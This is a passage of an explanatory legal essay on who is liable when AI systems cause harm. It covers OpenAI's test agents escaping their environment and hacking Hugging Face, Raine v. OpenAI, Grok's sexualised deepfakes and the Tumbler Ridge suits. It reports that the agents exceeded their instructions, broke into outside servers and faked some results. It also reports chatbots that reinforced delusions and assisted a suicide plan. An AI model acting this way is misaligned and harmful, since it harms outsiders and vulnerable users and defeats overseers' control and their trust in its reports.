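A negligence claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, as Keith summarises. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anybody but knowing that it could. Nelson wasn't sure AI models deserve the comparison. It also implies a stricter rule than negligence, because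 the owner of a wild animal is usually liable for the harm it causes even if he locked the cage.

Foreseeability may be the easiest part of the case against OpenAI to prove. OpenAI has called its agents' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", which would support a defence that it could not have foreseen the harm, but a claimant has to show only that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. The claimant could point out that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after learning that agents had seized one of its own services.

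The injury may be harder to establish. American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that intruders on its servers interfered with its property. A company that only lost customers because Hugging Face was busy with the attack would have a much weaker claim.

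The next developer whose agents escape will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the escape. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to companies, says the central issue is when an agent will hack somebody on its own, not whether it will. Thousands of companies have received similar advice since July, and a claimant can ask what they did with it. OpenAI's defence that every major developer has the same problem is also of limited use against a negligence claim. What other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but courts have accepted since a 1932 American case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

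The lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders (Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*). Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss from a risk that someone else chose to take.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

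Courts faced this problem long before computers. In 1860 contractors building a reservoir for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, found old mine shafts under the site and failed to block them properly. When Rylands filled the reservoir, the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the English courts held him liable in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The judge Colin Blackburn had written that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there "at his peril". The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

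American courts developed a similar rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the modern version, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. If an activity meets these conditions, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution.

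The rule makes it hard for a company that has lost control of an AI system to defend itself against both negligence and strict liability. Its best argument against negligence is that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the agents, but that is close to what the claimant has to prove for strict liability. The claimant also has trouble arguing both. Evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the test in June makes OpenAI look careless, but it weakens the strict-liability claim because it suggests that companies can test hacking agents safely enough with proper care.

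Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous. He was more broadly concerned that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets and insurance, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to sue. He therefore suggested that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger, uninsurable risk.

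For example, suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million, but the developer can ignore this because it could never pay the full $1 trillion. Suppose the model also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident for the same underlying reason. If the developer had to pay $100 million in punitive damages after that accident, its expected cost from the accident would also be $10 million, and it would have a reason to spend money on preventing both. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself called a warning shot, is the sort of case Weil had in mind.

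Courts would have to depart substantially from current practice to adopt the proposal. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that such awards should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. The damages would also depend on estimates of risks as small as one in 100,000, which would be little better than guesses. Strict liability would require a smaller change, though the physical-harm requirement would exclude many hacking cases, and a judge might decide that AI models are too common to count as unusual. Another judge could reasonably disagree by considering only the training of frontier models, which very few companies do.

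Weil also favoured compulsory insurance. Keith's panellists discussed the same idea, with the Price-Anderson Act as a model. The Act requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but caps their liability. But in November Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a court filing against the company.

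### Product liability

Product liability allows an injured person to sue a manufacturer over a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers when its user asked for a spreadsheet may well count as defective. If the manufacturer said it couldn't control the agent, that would mostly help the claimant. But it could also help the manufacturer, because many American courts require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible, and nobody yet knows how to build an agent that always obeys.

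Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has made legal responsibility for AI his main theme. In 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court. In RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he asked why AI should be treated differently from a defective toy car. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the bill would make developers liable for harm, including emotional distress, that they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The magazine objects that developers would spend time "bubble-wrapping" tools instead of keeping America's lead in AI.

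Product liability ordinarily applies to things a company has put on the market, as a toy company does with its toys. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Product law may therefore apply least to the accidents that best fit the loss-of-control framing, because they happen in the laboratory.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which governs products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. Claimants need not prove carelessness, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could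 not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. Hugging Face therefore could not use it, but the patients in the hospital example could sue the company that sold the scheduling agent if missing their treatment had injured them.

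The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. Once a claimant had shown that a company broke a relevant duty of care, the directive would in many cases have let the court presume that the breach caused the AI system's behaviour. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business attacked by an AI agent therefore still depends on its own country's rules on fault.

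### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean air or a clear road. Public nuisance claims suit governments because a court can order the defendant to remove the danger, not just pay for past injuries. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint in older homes, partly because they had promoted it while knowing its dangers. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a large nuisance award against an opioid manufacturer, holding that public nuisance did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

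Repeated losses of control help to prove a public nuisance because they suggest a continuing danger. It also doesn't matter much that nobody intended a particular attack. But a claimant would have difficulty showing that the public as a whole was affected, because a break-in at one company is normally a private matter for that company.

### Two lawsuits that treat "loss of control" differently

In November 2026, two groups of claimants sued OpenAI in San Francisco over similar events, within four days of each other. Both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and both use the idea of public nuisance, but they describe AI in almost opposite ways. Their claims about the companies are still allegations.

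| | California's suit | The nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Claimants | Rob Bonta, the state attorney general, for the people of California | Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI |
| Defendants | Two OpenAI entities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
| Main allegation | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and misled the public about it | The companies are building systems that they admit they can't control and that could cause a catastrophe |
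| Remedies sought | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment, surrender of profits, civil penalties | A freeze on developing the most advanced models |
| Companies' first response | OpenAI said the state was singling it out over an industry-wide problem | Meta declined to comment; the others did not immediately respond |

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its legal claim on the human-choice framing. His lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, ran its agents in a test environment with known flaws, and ignored or missed signs that they had got out. They blame an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety.

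Yet California's case relies heavily on loss of control. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it quotes current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". IBTimes UK, in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, cautions that the incidents are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests that nobody could have done anything, but he himself argues that OpenAI could not control its agents.

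Fifteen other states had already combined the two descriptions in August, in a joint demand to OpenAI. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said that "the AI weaponized itself", but she still blamed OpenAI, in the previous sentence, for managing the test badly (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California disputes that OpenAI cooperated. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company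 answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted emails. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to explain why it withheld the records while relying on its openness.

California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This looks doubtful. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led the company to its agents, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public announcement did come first, so the state may be referring to that. The difference is small, but it bears on how well OpenAI was monitoring its own tests.

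The penalties would be small for OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement to a customer separately. The orders to change its practices and surrender profits could cost OpenAI far more, and a judge who found a nuisance could supervise how it tests its models. To establish a nuisance, California has to persuade the court that the danger is public. Its examples of government databases and widely used websites support that argument better than the attack on Hugging Face does.

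The nonprofits start from the warnings that Bonta regards as a distraction. Their lawyers list the companies' predictions of disaster, then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI with "summoning the demon". According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofits argue that these statements show the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no reliable way to control them.

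A warning that attracts investors can later serve as evidence against whoever gave it, which complicates the charge that companies profit from frightening people. A flippant remark from 2015 is almost no evidence of what OpenAI knew about a model it built 11 years later. Anthropic's statement to investors about uninsurable harm is better evidence, because companies can be punished for misleading investors and lawyers check such documents closely. The best evidence is more specific, such as an internal record that a particular test environment was leaking.

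Using warnings in this way could also discourage companies from giving them. American courts generally don't let claimants use a defendant's safety improvements after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid punishing improvements. No similar rule protects someone who warned of a danger beforehand and carried on. This lack of protection seems right when a company knew of a specific hazard, but it might lead a developer's lawyers to advise executives to stop talking about risk altogether.

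The nonprofits have a harder case than the state in several respects. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property themselves, but the attorney general can sue without such a loss. The nonprofits also want much more than the state does. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence at all, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog on AI incidents. A judge who granted the freeze they seek would have to decide which models count as advanced and when the companies could start again. California judges can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to act as regulators, and this one seems a likely candidate.

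In the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, answers that the nonprofits are only asking the court to apply existing law to reckless conduct. If the case survives long enough, the nonprofits may obtain internal documents that other claimants can use, even if they lose. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled on California's suit by 17 November. In a separate case, Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was also pending, Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

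### Why hacking law doesn't fit

Rep. Lieu's office argued in support of his kill-switch bill that if a person had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, it would have been a felony. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff did not intend to access Hugging Face's servers, and the act cannot punish the agents, whatever they may have intended, because they are not people.

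Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained this difficulty to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of the people who create them. But he thought that both the civil and criminal parts of hacking law were poorly equipped to hold those people responsible, because the law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, similarly told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its company.

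Some lawyers think the act already offers a way around this. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider whether it could apply to a company whose AI agent did the hacking. They point to a provision on recklessness and suggest that a company might be liable if it deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside world. OpenAI's test roughly fits that description.

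However, the provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can bring a civil claim under the act, but they too would have to prove intentional access. Congress also excluded claims for negligent design of software, which is close to what many people accuse OpenAI of.

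When an employee commits a crime on the job for the company's benefit, American law can often attribute the employee's intention to the company. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, they could perhaps do the same with whatever intention it had, but if they treat it as a tool, it has no intention to attribute. Describing AI as a tool makes it easier to hold a company liable for carelessness but harder to convict the company of hacking, which requires intent. Critics who want criminal charges may therefore weaken their own case by calling AI a tool.

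A civil case may test the point before any prosecutor does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law and its Unfair Competition Law, Dickinson Wright reports. The group says OpenAI can't avoid the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'". AB 316 probably supports that claim. But the hacking law generally requires a person to act knowingly, and a claimant must still prove this under AB 316. In its published defence, OpenAI says it has since issued a report, slowed its work and held back a model. Those steps came after the attack, so they don't address either issue.

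Federal officials have shown little interest in applying the criminal law more broadly. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and should not punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal then altered. Both examples come from the misuse framing. The case of OpenAI's agents fits neither, because OpenAI had no criminal purpose and no criminal took its model. Here the framing does seem to influence enforcement, although Patel also cited limited resources, and the wording of the act would have discouraged him anyway.

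### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close this gap. Someone who knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop such conduct.

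Under the bill, OpenAI's liability would depend on what it knew and which precautions it took, rather than on whether it meant to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skill, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. The dispute would therefore be about its safeguards, as in an ordinary negligence case. A developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence, so the bill would not impose strict liability, although some news reports describe that as Hawley's aim.

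Its criminal penalties are harder to justify. Murphy said heads of AI companies could face prison, but "had reason to know" is a low standard for imprisoning someone. Fines or damages would give companies much the same incentive without requiring a jury to decide whether a chief executive ought to have read a particular alert. It is also unclear what it means for software to cause damage "recklessly". Recklessness ordinarily means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

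RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article, compares the bill with making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison is a good objection to a law that would make developers pay for every customer's crimes, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI system got out of its developer's own test environment without a criminal directing it. RedState's principle that whoever commits the act should be liable would leave Hugging Face with nobody to sue. The article's concern that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China is more serious, and several Republican senators share it.

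At the September hearing Hawley declined to judge whether AI threatens humanity, but he rejected "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him. His bill would apply whether the next attack comes from an agent with alarming abilities or from a badly configured test, so he doesn't need to settle which framing is correct. The Trump administration, which opposes most new AI rules, has not offered the companies protection either. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told lawmakers he opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI laboratories wanted.

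### Does calling AI a tool cover what nobody told it to do?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks existing law is enough for now. On 25 September he said he would resist descriptions of AI agents as things that "break loose" with wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). He also said audit trails had shown AI systems following instructions, even where companies had described the systems as beyond human control.

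That may be true of some incidents, including Anthropic's, but it poorly describes the largest one, the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack went beyond their instructions, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so. If a company is responsible only because it told the tool what to do, OpenAI could use Ferguson's reasoning to deny responsibility.

His conclusion can hold without that premise. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer may be liable for selling a dangerous car, or the owner for neglecting the brakes, even though neither told the car to keep moving. Likewise, a tool that does something nobody asked for is either faulty or was used carelessly. The tool view can therefore cover uninstructed acts, but only if it bases responsibility on the decisions to build the system, give it access and switch it on, rather than on instructions alone.

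The FTC's powers don't depend on whether an AI system followed its instructions. It can act against an unfair practice that causes consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, if the benefits don't outweigh the injury. It can also act against deceptive claims, such as a false assurance that tests take place in a sealed environment. It doesn't have to prove intent in either case. The Hugging Face case is difficult for the FTC because the immediate victims were companies and governments, and it would have to show an injury to consumers or a misleading promise to them.

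Ferguson has used similar reasoning to defend a developer. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because its customers could misuse it. His two positions are consistent because in both he holds the tool's user responsible, meaning the customer in Rytr's case and the developer in an internal test. A company can therefore expect the tool view to protect it only when someone else was using its product.

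The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. It reportedly concerns how the companies control their agents and handle consumers' data, and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. METR's inclusion is notable because much of the independent evidence about the July attack comes from it. Nobody has announced any findings. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC could act against companies that break their promises in the White House accord. That would give the accord some legal force, but the promises are vague and the FTC could choose not to act.

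He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is sensible, but the July agents faked some of their results, so a company that wants to defend itself with an audit trail will have to keep it where its agents can't edit it.

### Contracts that move the bill to customers

Most AI agents are used by businesses that did not build them. In those cases, the developer can limit its liability by contract, which is simpler than arguing about control. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that an unnamed large AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm finds it strange that this happened while Congress was considering how to put more liability on developers.

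Such a term determines which of the two companies that agreed to it pays. It can't stop an outsider from suing the developer, because the outsider never signed the contract, and it can't stop a regulator from investigating. In California, a contract also can't excuse a company from its own fraud or violation of the law. But if the contract also requires the customer to reimburse the developer for any damages, the customer may end up paying for a defect in a model that it had no means of inspecting.

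Customers share responsibility because they choose which passwords and accounts to give an agent. Rutherford (2026) reports a stronger view from the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who argues that existing law already makes whoever deployed the AI system liable. The distinction between developer and deployer doesn't matter for OpenAI's July test, because OpenAI was both. But an ordinary business could have to pay for behaviour that only the developer could have prevented. Courts do not always let developers avoid liability in this way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI hiring software was liable for discrimination as a legal agent of the employers who used it.

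In the hospital example, a "solely responsible" clause in the hospital's contract with the software company would not prevent patients from suing either of them. But if the hospital lost, it might be unable to recover any of the money from the company, even though the company had given the agent access to every record. A hospital with good lawyers would refuse the clause or demand a lower price for accepting it. A small clinic would probably sign whatever it received, and might not understand the clause until later.

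## When a person misuses an AI system, how much responsibility falls on its maker?

Calling something "misuse" places responsibility on the user, much as contracts do when they make customers "solely responsible". It assumes that the product has a proper use and that the user departed from it. The supplier usually defines proper use in its terms of service, which few people read, so a company could make almost any harm count as misuse by forbidding it in advance.

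In law and ethics, a supplier can't escape blame just by pointing to its product's intended use. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under one of them, the manufacturer's responsibility depends less on what the chair was made for than on whether the manufacturer should have expected people to stand on it and could reasonably have made it stronger.

### Foreseeable misuse

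A misuse is foreseeable if the supplier did not intend it but should have expected it. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that relies on misuse as a complete defence must prove that the use was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still reduce the damages the company owes if the user was careless.

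Foreseeing a misuse does not make a supplier responsible by itself, since every knife manufacturer knows that some people stab others. The supplier must also have done something wrong, usually in one of these ways:

- It chose a defective design when a safer one was practical, such as a medicine bottle without a child-resistant cap.
- It failed to warn users of a danger they were unlikely to notice.
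- It knew, or had good reason to know, that a particular customer was about to cause harm. A shopkeeper may sell an axe to a stranger, but not to one who has just said whom he wants to kill.

A supplier can be responsible even if the user committed a crime. American courts sometimes hold a business liable for a stranger's crime if it carelessly failed to guard against that kind of crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and an intruder attacks a tenant. In the hospital example, the company that gave its agent access to every record can't treat the clerk's dishonesty as a surprise, because a clerk who wants to falsify a waiting list is a fairly predictable user of scheduling software.

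Blaming the supplier does not excuse the user. A court has to divide the damages between them, but both can deserve serious blame for the same harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that he started by asking for help with homework, that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT still helped him plan his death.

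*OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, in Gizmodo, quotes OpenAI's November 2025 claim that the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" could have been a cause of his death. The longer passage in PC Gamer shows that OpenAI blamed this misuse for the harm "in whole or in part", which left room for shared responsibility. The company also relied on its terms of service, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. Defence lawyers commonly plead every available argument at this stage because they may lose the right to raise any they omit. The list is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of Raine than the angry coverage suggested.

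"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in the list, because a company that writes a rule against using its product for self-harm has foreseen that somebody might. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, which would be more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It published that estimate six months after Raine died in April, so it doesn't prove what the company knew at the time. The flags on his own account would be better evidence of that.

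OpenAI has a better argument about warnings. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted, and that he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people. This supports the view that ChatGPT was not the only cause, or perhaps not a cause at all. But it also suggests that the software detected danger more than 100 times and let the conversation continue. A warning label on a ladder works because the reader can act on it, but a warning is a much poorer precaution for someone in a mental-health crisis. The case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to end such conversations or alert somebody.

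"Misuse" is probably also the wrong word for a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot that its maker designed to be friendly. In October 2026, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* still described the allegations in the wrongful-death cases against OpenAI as unproven.

### Grok and the person holding the pen

Shortly before Christmas 2025, xAI added an image-editing button to Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Some people used it to undress women and children in photographs without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. One analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* found that Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, by the law scholar Vergnolle (2026), puts the number of child sexual abuse images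 at 23,000 or more.

An X user defended Grok by comparing it to a pen, saying that "the person holding it" decides what to write. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X repeated this warning and promised to suspend accounts and work with the police, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X's statement contained no apology or plan to change Grok, although an xAI employee had said the team was looking into tighter guardrails.

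The people who asked for these pictures did wrong, and Musk was right to threaten them with consequences. But the comparison with a pen fails because a pen can't produce a realistic picture at a stranger's request, and its manufacturer is not there to refuse. xAI's software made each image, and the company could have blocked it. Within weeks X did restrict such images, first by limiting image editing to paying users and then by blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These changes were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

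Regulators asked mostly about the company's conduct. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, tried to keep illegal images from users, removed them quickly and protected children from pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

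In British law, anything an AI system generates counts as user-generated content once a user shares it on a social network, and the network then has duties to manage the risk (Mondaq, *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, 2026). A law can therefore accept the misuse framing's view that the user made the picture and still hold the company responsible. But the British law doesn't apply to some chatbots whose output only the user sees. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, and had to rely on persuading xAI to restrict it.

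In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, according to Vergnolle, who notes that X's risk reports under EU law had never mentioned Grok. She doubts that Europe needs more AI rules as much as it needs to enforce its existing ones. Since 2 December a new EU rule has banned selling, deploying or using an AI system that undresses people in images without their consent. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that removing such images afterwards was "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

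### When a company has already noticed the user

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after automated tools and human investigators flagged it. The company considered telling the police but decided the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. She got around the ban by opening a second account.

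In April, families of victims of a school shooting in Canada filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California, claiming wrongful death, negligence and product liability (WTOP News, *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that several employees recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI refused in order to protect its reputation. Students and teachers brought 30 more suits in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI says it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools for violence and has improved how it assesses threats and detects banned users who return.

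OpenAI can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger from this user, because its own staff had discussed one. It is less clear whether their knowledge created a duty to act. American law usually doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. But in *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who has reason to believe a patient will seriously hurt someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. A judge would have to decide whether a company that monitors private conversations for threats is enough like a therapist to have the same duty.

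OpenAI had a good reason to set some threshold for calling the police. Novelists and angry teenagers write about violence too, and a company that reported all of them would send officers to many harmless people. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI applied its threshold sensibly, because few details of the shooter's conversations are public.

The families also call the attack a foreseeable result of OpenAI's design choices. That claim doesn't depend on what any employee knew, but the families will have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. This is much harder to prove than OpenAI's failure to make a phone call.

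In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court affects how much the families could recover. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and parents of a wrongfully killed child often can't recover anything in British Columbia, according to the families' lawyers in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). If OpenAI wins this argument, the cases will move without a ruling on who was responsible.

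### State lawsuits over advertising and design

A claim about misleading advertising avoids much of the argument about misuse, because the advertising would already have been misleading before anyone misused the product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers while knowing that it was dangerous. Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, and it is suing Altman personally because he allegedly chose which features to release.

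Florida's lawyers blame OpenAI for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, publicly humiliating professionals and eroding users' critical thinking. The misuse defence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others, because an adult professional who doesn't check a chatbot's work bears more responsibility for the result than a suicidal child whom it encourages. Before suing, Florida's attorney general had begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI denies any connection.

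On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer-protection laws and accuse OpenAI of recklessly pursuing profit, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Their main complaint about ChatGPT's design is that OpenAI made it agreeable to win users' trust, so it reinforces delusions and goes along with plans for violence. If they are right, many of the people harmed didn't misuse ChatGPT, because its design encouraged them to trust it.

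OpenAI will struggle to claim it had no notice of this fault. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" responses, linking chatbots to at least six deaths. Several of those deaths had already occurred by then, and the letter can't show what OpenAI knew before it was sent.

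One remedy the states seek fits these harms badly. They want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to the Reuters account in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). This restriction would address a loss of control, but a chatbot can encourage someone's delusion without being able to improve itself. OpenAI's spokesman replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving parental controls and other protections. The states have yet to prove their claims.

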